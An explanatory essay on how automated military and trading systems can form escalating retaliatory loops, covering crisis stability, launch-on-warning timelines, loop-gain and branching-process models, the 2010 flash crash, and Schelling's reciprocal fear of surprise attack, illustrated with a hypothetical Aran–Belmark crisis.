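# Retaliatory strike cycles between automated military systems and the stability of first and second strikes

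## First strikes, second strikes and crisis stability

A retaliatory cycle is a sequence in which each side's strike, or readiness to strike, leads the other to strike or become readier to strike. Between two nuclear-armed states, such a cycle could destroy both, and since the 1950s strategists have studied how one might start. As Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, many countries already automate parts of early warning, command and missile targeting. A system that detects an attack and responds by rule can carry out its side's part of the cycle before any person has made a decision.

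### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence by retaliation means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with unacceptable damage. The threat is weak if the attack can destroy the forces that would retaliate. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's ability to strike back. Its natural targets are missile silos, bomber bases, submarines in port, and the command posts and radio links through which leaders would order a reply. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive. The United States spreads its nuclear weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers partly so that no single attack can destroy them all. According to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, many officials count the command network as a "fourth leg" of this triad, since a surviving missile is useless if its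 crew never receives the order.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) argues that such a balance is stable only if each side could still retaliate after being attacked first, so equal numbers alone do not make it safe. Two gunfighters in a Western are evenly matched, and each can kill the other, but the one who draws first survives. Each therefore has a reason to shoot first, and knowing that the other has the same reason gives him a second one. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first.

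Schelling made the same point with bombers. A fleet of 200 that no attack can reach may be worth as much as a fleet of 2,000 in which each aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, because both leave about 200 to retaliate. The larger fleet is more dangerous to own, because it gives both sides a reason to strike first: the enemy could destroy 1,800 bombers, which the owner would lose by waiting. The uncomfortable implication is that weapons fit only for destroying cities are stabilising, while accurate weapons that can find the other side's missiles and bombers tempt their owner to use them early. An owner whose forces can survive an attack also has less need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm.

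### Crisis stability and strategic stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when it thinks war may be near. First-strike advantage threatens this stability. It is how much better a side fares by striking first than by being struck first.

"Strategic stability" is a looser term. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three meanings that the US arms-control negotiator Edward Warner distinguished. The narrowest is that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build more of them (arms-race stability). A wider meaning is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and the widest is a world of peaceful and harmonious relations. Governments switch between these meanings, so two people can argue about whether missile defence is "stabilising" only because they are using the word differently.

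Crisis stability covers more than hardware. Cold War modellers worked mostly on what they could count, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles. Acton calls this part first-strike stability and considers it necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, because bad advice, misread signals and pressure also push leaders towards pre-emption. The feared attack need not be all-out. A state that expects a nuclear attack might fire a few weapons to frighten its opponent into backing down, and Acton thinks this is much more likely than an attempt to disarm the other side completely.

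Some strategists reject the concept of crisis stability. In 1988 Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter objected that it treats war as the product of a misunderstanding about who is about to attack, whereas they held that states fight over politics. Acton agrees that states fight over politics but denies that this undermines the concept. Once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is still better that neither side feels driven to shoot out of fear that the other will. That seems right, but it limits what the analysis that follows can explain, because a dangerous arrangement of forces can turn a crisis into a war but something else has to cause the crisis.

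### From sensor to strike

Any armed response, from a ship's gun to a nuclear arsenal, follows the same five steps. Sensors detect something, people or software classify it, a person or system decides how to respond, the weapons launch, and the side that fired assesses what it hit and what is coming back. For nuclear weapons, the sensors, communications, people and procedures that carry out these steps make up nuclear command and control. The American system has more than 250 components. Cortino and Murphy describe its two requirements as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise.

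*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, by the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair (2019), gives a timeline for the U.S. decision to launch nuclear weapons in response to an attack by Russian land-based missiles.

| Step | Event | Minutes after Russian launch |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Infrared satellites see the hot rocket plumes | 1 |
| Classify | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat | 4 |
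| Classify | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight and confirm the attack | 10–15 |
| Decide | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president, who then deliberates | 9–17 |
| Launch | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | 17–20 |
| Launch | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles | 20–22 |
| Launch | Land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 |
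| – | Russian warheads begin to explode on US soil | 27–30 |

US warheads would reach Russia 50 to 60 minutes after the first launch. Blair's timetable does not list assessment as a separate step, but assessment links each state's chain to the other's, because one state's launch is what the other state's sensors detect.

An automated response is military action that a system starts by a preset or learned rule, without a fresh human decision. Classification leads straight to launch. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike, so the chain stops at "decide" until someone acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, so a supervisor who is slow, confused or away from the desk in effect approves the strike. Horowitz and colleagues call a system tightly coupled when one action directly causes the next and leaves little time or visibility for anyone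 to step in.

Keeping a person in the loop is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 2003, American operators of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. They had final authority to fire in both cases, but they trusted an automated radar picture that was wrong. A famous counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer's report of incoming missiles in 1983.

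Human control over the use of nuclear weapons still has wide support. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use them, though Cortino and Murphy note that no legal framework binds nuclear-armed states to do so. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state confident in its second-strike capability has little to gain from automating it, while a state that doubts its own may be more willing to accept the risks. Perimeter, the semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership were killed, fits this pattern.

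### When to answer

A state that believes missiles are on their way can respond at three points. Launch on warning means launching before the attack lands, on evidence from one type of sensor. Launch under attack also means launching before the attack lands, but only after two independent types of sensor, in practice satellites and radars, have detected it. Riding out an attack means waiting until it has landed before deciding whether to retaliate.

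These terms are used inconsistently. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a defence of current policy in War on the Rocks, treats the first two as interchangeable and quotes the State Department's denial that the United States has any such doctrine. It responds to *Launch Under Attack*, also in War on the Rocks, in which Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that "launch on warning" is the accurate name for both, since no number of satellites and radars can tell whether an incoming warhead is armed. The two-sensor distinction is still useful because it marks how much evidence a state requires before it takes an irrevocable step.

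American planners came to these options through their interest in pre-emption. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that officials around 1960 were unwilling to base a strategy on absorbing a Soviet strike, but were unlikely to get the early intelligence that pre-emption requires. Sensors that could detect a launch offered an option between pre-empting a strike and absorbing one. According to the National Security Archive (2019), both launch on warning and launch under attack entered the US nuclear war plan under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan.

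The problem is how little time a leader would have to decide whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, estimates that long-range missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. A leader's decision time runs only from a credible warning to the last moment at which crews could still carry out a launch order. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than 10 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. Montoya and Kemp give a range from 20 minutes down to zero, with zero for submarines close to the shore.

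These estimates differ partly because they start counting at different points. In Blair's timetable, the president has about seven minutes between the briefing and the choice, or between two and seven if the president also insists on radar confirmation. A submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight would land before the deadline for the choice in that timetable. Russian leaders may have less time, since Postol (2022) estimated that their radar would give them seven or eight minutes' warning of submarine-launched missiles.

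Haste of this kind means the president might fail to answer a real attack or might respond to a false alarm (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Lewis adds that nobody can countermand the order afterwards. Riding out the attack before responding removes the danger of acting on a false alarm, provided that enough forces survive to make retaliation credible.

The evidence suggests that enough US nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on 400 American silos, 10,000 times for each of four plans, and assumed that every Russian missile worked perfectly. One warhead per silo left about 205 missiles intact. An attack with every deployed Russian ballistic missile left about 102, in addition to roughly 1,000 warheads on submarines. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review likewise stated that US forces can withstand an initial attack and do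 not rely on launching under one. Defenders of the option to launch under attack answer that a president need not use it and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that an enemy has more to fear if it could face either a fast or a slow response. However, US forces are very secure, and a country with a smaller arsenal might not have enough weapons left to retaliate.

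China is moving towards the faster postures. In December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that China has radars and infrared satellites to support a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes. Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* judges, without high confidence, that China probably has no firm two-sensor rule. Chinese military researchers are working on software that combines readings from many sensors into one assessment. This can filter out one sensor's errors, but it can also hide which sensor produced the alarm, so officers might launch on warning while believing they were launching under attack.

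### Two cycles

The term "retaliatory cycle" refers to two different processes. One is a cycle of strikes, in which each side responds to actual strikes by the other. When one side fires, the other side's systems detect the attack and launch a strike, which triggers the same sequence on the first side. The cycle needs a first shot to begin, but that shot can be accidental. The cycle's speed is limited by how quickly both sides' systems can go from detection to launch.

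A cycle of fear can build before anyone fires a shot. Each side's preparations give the other more reason to strike first, and the other side's response does the same in return. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and built a formal model of it. Acton describes a real incident that shows part of such a cycle. In August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft from them. Dispersal protects bombers, but to the other side it can look like preparation for an attack. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, a paper from CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, observes that even routine steps to ready forces for a possible war can work against the diplomacy meant to prevent it.

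In a cycle of strikes, automation removes the pause in which someone might have held back. An automated system can also worsen a cycle of fear even when idle, because the other side has to plan around what it might do.

In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed states, Aran and Belmark, are in dispute over a strait. On Monday, Aran moves its truck-mounted missiles out of their garages and into the forest so that no single strike can destroy them. Belmark's satellites photograph the empty garages. A state preparing to attack would also have emptied them, so Belmark puts its own missiles on alert to launch on warning and sends two submarines towards Aran's coast, which cuts Aran's warning time from 30 minutes to 10. By Wednesday, neither side has fired, but the generals who advised Aran's president on Monday to ride out any attack now say that, if war is coming, Aran should strike first.

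On Thursday night, an Aranese patrol drone loses its navigation signal and drifts over Belmark's shore. A coastal battery there fires at any unidentified aircraft unless the battery's operator objects within eight seconds, and it launches a missile while the operator is still reading the screen. Aran's coastal launchers are set to fire at any radar that has guided a missile onto an Aranese craft, and they do so. Belmark's battery tracks the incoming missile back to its launcher and fires again. Four minutes and three exchanges later, while both duty officers are still on the phone with their superiors, an Aranese missile destroys a radar that Belmark also used to watch for nuclear attack. Belmark's leaders now have a gap in their warning coverage and don't know where Aran's missiles are. They interpret the gap as the start of the first strike they have expected since Monday.

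## How one automated strike can trigger the next

In the exchange between Aran and Belmark, each missile drew exactly one missile in reply. An exchange like that stays the same size and continues until someone intervenes or one side runs out of missiles. Small changes to the firing rules would have changed the outcome. If Aran's launchers had fired two missiles for each incoming one, each round would have been twice the size of the last. The firing would probably have stopped within minutes if Belmark's battery had answered only every other missile.

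*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems can go wrong together, calls this kind of arrangement a feedback loop. A system's output becomes part of its own input, which either amplifies or dampens what the system does. For automated forces, a single number determines which effect occurs.

### Loop gain

Suppose that, on average, each strike by side A draws b strikes from side B, and each strike by B draws a strikes from A. One strike by A then leads to b strikes by B, which lead to ab more by A. The product ab is the loop gain, the factor by which the number of strikes is multiplied each time both sides respond. The exchange grows if the loop gain is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

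When the gain is below 1, the expected size of the exchange is easy to work out. Let A fire once by mistake. A's strikes over the whole exchange add up to 1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ and so on, a series that sums to 1/(1 − ab). B fires b strikes for each of these, so the total for both sides is, on average:

(1 + b)/(1 − ab)

If both sides answer half of the strikes against them, using one weapon each time, a single mistaken strike leads to an average of 2 strikes, including the first. The average rises to 10 if both sides answer nine in ten, and to 100 if they answer 99 in 100. A small increase in the share of strikes answered therefore adds far more strikes when that share is already close to 1.

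A government could tighten them that far without noticing. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders toughen their defence policies during negotiations to show strength, and write each change directly into their drones. One border violation then sets off an automated response, which crosses another line and sets off the next response, and so on. Loosening the rules again is difficult in practice and makes leaders look weak at home. The scenario is speculative, but it is a believable way for ab to rise gradually, since each change raises only one of the two factors and looks modest by itself.

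Neither side can work out the gain from its own rules alone. Suppose A answers every strike with two, while B answers only 40 per cent of strikes, with one weapon each. The gain is 0.8, so B's restraint is enough to make the exchange die out. An exchange that starts with an accidental strike by A involves 7 strikes on average, compared with 15 if B strikes first by accident, because A then responds first and has the more aggressive rule.

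The value of b depends on every step between B's sensors and its launchers. If B detects 90 per cent of strikes, its software classifies 80 per cent of those as attacks, and it fires two weapons in reply to each, then b is 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44. A human reviewer who rejects half of the proposed replies cuts b to 0.72. If A has the same equipment but no reviewer, the gain is 1.44 × 0.72, or about 1.04, and the exchange still grows slowly. If both sides have such a reviewer, the gain is about 0.52. A reviewer who approves every reply slows the exchange but doesn't change the gain.

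Only actions that hit or threaten the other side add to the gain. Warships have had automated defences against incoming missiles since the 1980s, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre noted in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Destroying a missile in mid-air adds almost nothing to the gain because it gives the enemy's sensors little to respond to, but automated fire at the launcher adds a good deal.

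An action short of a strike, such as a radar lock, can also start a loop. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how an American Patriot battery's radar locked onto an American F-16 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

### When the gain is above 1

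When the gain is above 1, the series has no finite sum, so the average number of strikes is infinite. This average is misleading because many mistakes would still not escalate. In its first few rounds, an exchange consists of only a handful of strikes and might end by chance.

A branching process can model how one strike triggers the next. It describes a population in which each member has a random number of offspring. Here the members are strikes and the offspring are replies. Suppose the number of replies to any strike, by either side, follows a Poisson distribution (the standard pattern for counts of independent events) with mean m. An exchange that starts with one strike dies out only if the chains started by all of its replies also die out, so the probability q that it dies out satisfies q = e^(−m(1 − q)). A computer can solve this equation for any m.

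| Mean replies per strike | Loop gain | Chance of no reply at all | Chance of growth without limit | Average total strikes if the exchange dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 30% | 31% | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 22% | 58% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 14% | 80% | 1.7 |

A record of harmless incidents is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If each strike draws an average of 1.2 replies, the exchanges set off by three mistaken strikes in a row would all end on their own about a third of the time, and both governments might conclude that their systems were safe together.

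The table assumes that replies are independent of one another, which is doubtful for machines. Scharre notes in his CNAS report that people make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment, whereas copies of one program can all fail in the same way. Suppose that 12 launchers share the same software, and that nine strikes in ten draw no reply while one in ten draws a reply from all 12. The mean is still 1.2 replies per strike, but the chance of a runaway exchange drops from 31 per cent to about 3 per cent. Such a force could look safe for years, but if a runaway exchange did start, the first reply would be a salvo of 12.

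Strikes can grow without limit only in the mathematics. In practice, each side has a finite number of weapons, and some strikes destroy launchers before they can fire, so growth slows as stocks run down and eventually stops. This limits the size of the disaster, but the limit is high for large arsenals.

### How many round trips fit before people can act

Whether the limit matters depends on how long the exchange runs before people stop it. Suppose they need 10 minutes to notice the exchange, understand it and switch it off. If a round trip takes 30 seconds, 20 round trips pass in that time, and with a gain of 1.2 the number of strikes per round trip grows by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. By then A alone would have fired about 225 strikes. If A had only 100 missiles, it would have run out after eight minutes, before anyone intervened.

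The same gain has very different results at other speeds. The round-trip times below are illustrative and assume that each side replies only after a strike has landed.

| Type of exchange | Round trip | Round trips in 10 minutes | Growth at a gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated cyberattacks | 5 seconds | 120 | 3 billion times, if targets did not run out |
| Short-range missiles or drones | 30 seconds | 20 | 38 times |
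| Missiles with 5-minute flights | 10 minutes | 1 | 1.2 times |
| Missiles with 30-minute flights | 60 minutes | 0 | None |

Ten minutes may be optimistic if operators don't understand the system's behaviour. Scharre's report gives examples from outside the military. When the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began to fail in 1979, its operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. The crew of Apollo 13 and their ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings. An exchange with 30-second round trips and a gain of 1.2 would grow almost 500-fold in that time.

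### Two loops between trading programs

Programs owned by rivals have already formed loops with a gain above 1. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main US share indices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then rebounded. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares.

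At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. According to the findings' executive summary, the program was set to make up 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that many had taken the fund more than five hours.

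High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Under the 9 per cent rule, one contract changing hands about 11 times was enough for the program to sell another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and less than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders remained.

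At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could place, change or withdraw orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no trades until it had set a new price by auction. Buyers came back, and the price stabilised and then rose. The pause was enough to stop the fall, even though nobody had repaired the fund's program and it went on selling until about 2:51.

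Stopping everyone at once had calmed the futures market, but pauses did less good in the market for individual shares, where firms stopped separately. Many firms had set their own programs to stop after a sharp fall so that staff could check what was happening. Some then traded less and many left the market altogether, which left fewer buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. A few shares changed hands for one cent and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges later agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

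The official account has critics. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day, and Scharre's report notes that independent researchers suspect several causes. The report also concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse, which is what matters for the comparison with war.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined four days of transactions in the contract and found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices collapsed. This is more troubling than a malfunction would have been, because the problem lay in the combination of programs and testing each one separately would not have revealed it.

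In the spring of 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs formed a much slower loop, which the biologist Michael Eisen described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a post preserved in the AI Incident Database. Each seller offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other program then set its price at 1.270589 times that new price. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order.

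Multiplying 0.9983 by 1.270589 gives a loop gain of about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. Neither rule looks dangerous by itself, and one only ever undercuts a competitor. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the cheaper copy dropped to $106.23, and the other soon fell to $134.97.

If the loop had started from about that level, it would have needed 51 round trips, or more than seven weeks, to reach its peak, but a slow loop can climb as high as a fast one if nobody is watching it.

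### The flash war argument

Scharre compared flash crashes with autonomous weapons in his 2016 report, and in 2018 he wrote in *Foreign Policy* of a "flash war". In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that if several countries automate their defences, an error could start a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to stop. As evidence that governments are willing to automate their defences, they cite MonsterMind. According to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing this system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Reports suggested that a later version might also strike back without human involvement.

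Competition may make each side feel that it has to match the other's speed, even if it distrusts its own machines. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster but chose badly. Every second that either side saves shortens each exchange of strikes, so more exchanges can happen in the time that people need to react.

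A flash war requires a gain above 1 and many round trips before people can act. The argument's supporters have good evidence that machines are fast but much less evidence about the gain. If the gain is below 1, speed only ends the exchange sooner. At a gain of 0.8, for example, 20 round trips shrink an exchange to about 1 per cent of its original size. The flash crash proves that programs built by rivals can form a loop that grows, but we can't infer from it whether military programs would do so. Scharre himself says there are no real historical examples of accidental wars.

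However, the gain may well be high without anyone knowing it. Rivals keep their algorithms secret, so neither side can calculate how the two will interact. Secrecy is hard to give up, because an enemy who can predict an automated system can also manipulate it. Military systems may also pursue victory in a single engagement, and a system that escalates to win one may do its job well and still help to start a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, compares this to selling shares in a falling market, which makes sense for each seller but deepens the crash for everyone.

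The main objection to the flash war argument is that weapons take time to arrive, however fast the computers are. Scharre largely accepts this. He estimates that missiles might take 20 minutes to reach their targets, an exchange of missile salvos would last for hours, and a ground invasion would take at least days. He makes an exception for cyberspace, where a conflict could be over in minutes. He also expects automation to displace people there much sooner than on land, where he thinks fighting at machine speed may be 30 or 40 years away.

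The objection is strong for long-range nuclear forces. Warheads take 30 minutes to fly in each direction, so people have time to act before the first strike and the reply to it have both landed. A state under attack also gains little by replying before the incoming warheads force it to, and waiting lets it collect evidence from more sensors. But a state loses this protection if it automates launch on warning. Two such states could each respond to the other's launches within minutes, while every warhead was still in the air.

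Even then, loop gain would be the wrong measure for a nuclear exchange. A state that believed itself under nuclear attack would probably launch a large part of its arsenal at once, so one false alarm and one reply could be the entire war. Loop gain suits exchanges that start small and can repeat quickly, which means those involving cyberattacks, drones and short-range missiles. Delay also does least to prevent these exchanges. They could still set off a slower and larger one, as the loss of Belmark's radar threatened to do.

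Keeping people involved is not a complete solution either. Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that human oversight may only postpone escalation, and that human intervention can make it worse, as they think it did in 2010 when investors joined the selling. The official findings only partly support this. Some firms deepened the fall in individual shares by stopping to check their data, but prices recovered once people had had time to finish checking and return to the market.

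### Where the comparison with war fails

A financial exchange has authority over every trader and can stop them all at once, but nobody has that authority over two countries at war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that this rules out simply copying the market's safeguard, although they propose a treaty-based version for military systems. A state can end a loop by itself if it stops responding, as the cheaper bookseller did. The bookseller lost nothing by stopping, but the state would have to leave the enemy's last strikes unanswered and trust that no more were coming.

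Markets also have ways to recover that battlefields lack. When a sound share falls to one cent, buyers seeking a profit push the price back up, and the exchanges can cancel the worst trades afterwards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a market crash costs only money. Deaths in battle cannot be reversed, and they give leaders a reason to go on fighting after the machines have stopped. Scharre worries about public demands for revenge like those that followed the sinking of the American battleship *Maine* in 1898.

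Automated warfare is safer than automated trading in one respect, because a missile can be fired only once. Traders can pass the same contract back and forth for as long as the market is open, and its price has no upper limit. An exchange of strikes between two small forces might end harmlessly because both had run out of ammunition.

Planners should worry most about how little practice automated forces may have had against each other, compared with trading programs. Trading programs interact every day, and their failures leave records that regulators can study. Scharre's report says that sudden price falls trigger a handful of automatic trading halts on an average day, and that there were more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. The automated forces of two hostile states may never have exchanged fire before a crisis, so their loop gain could be measured for the first time during a war.

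## How fear of attack on each side feeds the other's

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether a cycle of fear alone could lead two rational opponents into a war that neither wanted. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, published the paper, and Schelling reprinted it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Schelling begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and shoot first to save himself. The householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar of thinking this, and the burglar may suspect that suspicion in turn. Business partners who could each run off with the firm's money face the same problem, as do gang members who could each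 inform on the others.

Schelling asked whether a temptation to attack that was too weak to matter by itself could grow as each side allowed for the other's fear, and then for the other's fear of its own fear. He considered giving each layer of "he thinks I think" its own probability and combining them. He dropped the idea because no rule connects one layer to the next, so a player would have to guess each probability separately.

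### How much danger a calculating side will tolerate

Schelling's first model reduces the problem to four outcomes. The table shows what each is worth to Aran, and Belmark's payoffs mirror Aran's.

| | Belmark holds back | Belmark attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Aran holds back | 1 | −h |
| Aran attacks | h | 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, and suffering one is worth −h. If both attack at once, neither gains surprise and both get 0. The first-strike advantage is the difference between h and −h, or 2h. For real forces, it depends on factors such as how many missiles a first strike would destroy. As long as h is below 1, both sides prefer peace to any other outcome.

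Schelling then gives each side a basic chance of attacking even when it has no good reason to. Its leaders might be irrational or secretly prefer war, or someone might launch by mistake. Each side knows its own chance of attacking this way and the other's.

Let P be the chance that Belmark attacks unprovoked. If Aran holds back, it gets 1 with probability 1 − P and loses h with probability P, which averages 1 − P − Ph. If Aran attacks, it gets h with probability 1 − P and nothing otherwise, which averages h − Ph. The term Ph appears in both and cancels, so holding back is better as long as:

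P < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, Aran can tolerate any chance below 0.5.

| Chance that the other side attacks unprovoked | Value of holding back | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

### Why calculation alone does not compound fear

Suppose each side has a basic 0.2 chance of attacking, and would attack out of fear only if it put the other's chance of attacking above 0.5. Aran might worry that Belmark's fear of Aran adds to the 0.2. But Belmark knows that Aran's chance is also 0.2 unless Aran attacks out of fear, and Aran faces the same threshold. Further layers of reasoning lead back to the same 0.2 on each side, which is too low to justify an attack.

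If both chances are 0.8, both sides attack deliberately and get a payoff of 0. An enforceable promise not to attack on purpose would raise the average payoff to 0.04, even though each side would still have a 0.8 chance of attacking anyway. If only one side's chance is 0.8, the safer side attacks in self-defence, and the more dangerous side attacks too because it expects this.

Mutual fear adds nothing to the chance of attack below the limit and makes war certain above it, so it cannot raise a 20 per cent chance of attack to 30 per cent. This result went against Schelling's own intuition.

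Schelling got the same result when he let the two sides take turns, with a small chance of an unprovoked attack at each turn. The result depends on the total chance over all the turns to come, to which he applies the same limit. A 2 per cent chance per turn adds up to more than 50 per cent by the 35th turn. In a crisis that both sides expect to last that long, whoever moves first attacks at once, even though the danger on any one turn is small.

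The result depends on Schelling's generous assumption that two rational sides who both prefer peace will recognise this and trust each other to choose it. If Aran feels certain that Belmark will attack, for whatever reason, attacking is Aran's best response even when both basic chances are zero. The same is true for Belmark, so war is always one self-consistent outcome of this game. Schelling admits that the assumption is weaker when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, since one side may then attack just to be safe.

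Another odd implication of the first model is that a side can gain by losing the ability to surprise its enemy. Suppose that Belmark's basic chance is 0.6 and Aran's is 0.2, with h still at 0.5. Belmark is over the limit, so Aran attacks, Belmark anticipates this, and both get 0. If Aran could not surprise Belmark, attacking would always bring Aran 0, while holding back is worth 0.1, so Aran would hold back. Belmark would then have only Aran's basic chance of 0.2 to fear, and would hold back as well.

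If surprise attacks by either side succeed only with probability Q, the limit rises from 1 − h to 1 − Qh. If Q is 0.5, each side in the example could tolerate a chance of up to 0.75. Schelling compares the two sides to wary partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

### How fear does compound

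Fear compounds if it changes how likely each side is to attack, rather than feeding into a yes-or-no decision. Schelling returns to his example of a householder facing a burglar and supposes that both may shoot from nervousness. The more the householder fears being shot, the more likely he is to shoot. The burglar sees this and grows more nervous, which frightens the householder further.

A government can behave in the same way without anyone panicking. Schelling imagines a body voting on whether to attack, with members who tolerate different levels of danger. Each time the danger rises, a few more members favor attacking. If chance also affects who turns up to vote, the probability of a majority for attack rises smoothly with the danger.

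His main example is a warning system, which can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. For a given budget, the owner can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. Let R be the system's reliability, the probability that it identifies a real attack in time, and let B be the probability that a false alarm leads its owner to attack. If the owner demands less evidence before responding, both R and B rise.

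Suppose Aran can choose between three settings. In this invented example, h is 0.5, Belmark's warning system detects 90 per cent of attacks, and Aran attacks only in response to an alarm. The last three columns show Aran's average payoff for different chances of an attack by Belmark.

| Aran's setting | Real attacks caught (R) | Chance of attacking on a false alarm (B) | Belmark's chance 5% | Belmark's chance 20% | Belmark's chance 40% |
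|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 0.936 | 0.756 | 0.518 |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 0.930 | 0.775 | 0.569 |
| Loose | 99% | 4% | 0.914 | 0.769 | 0.575 |

Aran does best with the strict setting when Belmark's chance of attacking is below about 9 per cent, the medium setting when it is between about 9 and 30 per cent, and the loose setting when it is higher. Even if Aran's leaders remain calm and calculate correctly throughout, the chance that they attack by mistake rises eightfold.

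### Reaction slopes

Belmark's leaders do the same calculation about Aran. When Aran loosens its threshold, it becomes more dangerous to Belmark, so Belmark loosens its own. Belmark's reaction slope measures the strength of this response as the number of percentage points its B rises for each one-point rise in Aran's B.

Suppose each side's B equals 0.01 plus s times the other's B, where 0.01 is the level each would accept if the other never made mistakes and s is the slope. If both sides settle at the same level, then B = 0.01 + sB, so B = 0.01/(1 − s). In the table, both sides start at 1 per cent and repeatedly adjust to each other.

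| Slope on both sides | After 1 adjustment | After 5 | After 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 8.9% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 21% | No level |
| 1.1 | 2.1% | 7.7% | 64% | No level |

The two slopes can differ. Schelling shows that the balance is stable only if their product, the loop gain of the cycle of fear, is below 1. If Aran has a slope of 1.5 and Belmark one of 0.5, the product is 0.75. Belmark's weaker reaction offsets Aran's overreaction, and they settle at 10 per cent for Aran and 6 per cent for Belmark. If Belmark's slope rose to 0.7, the product would be 1.05, and no stable level would exist.

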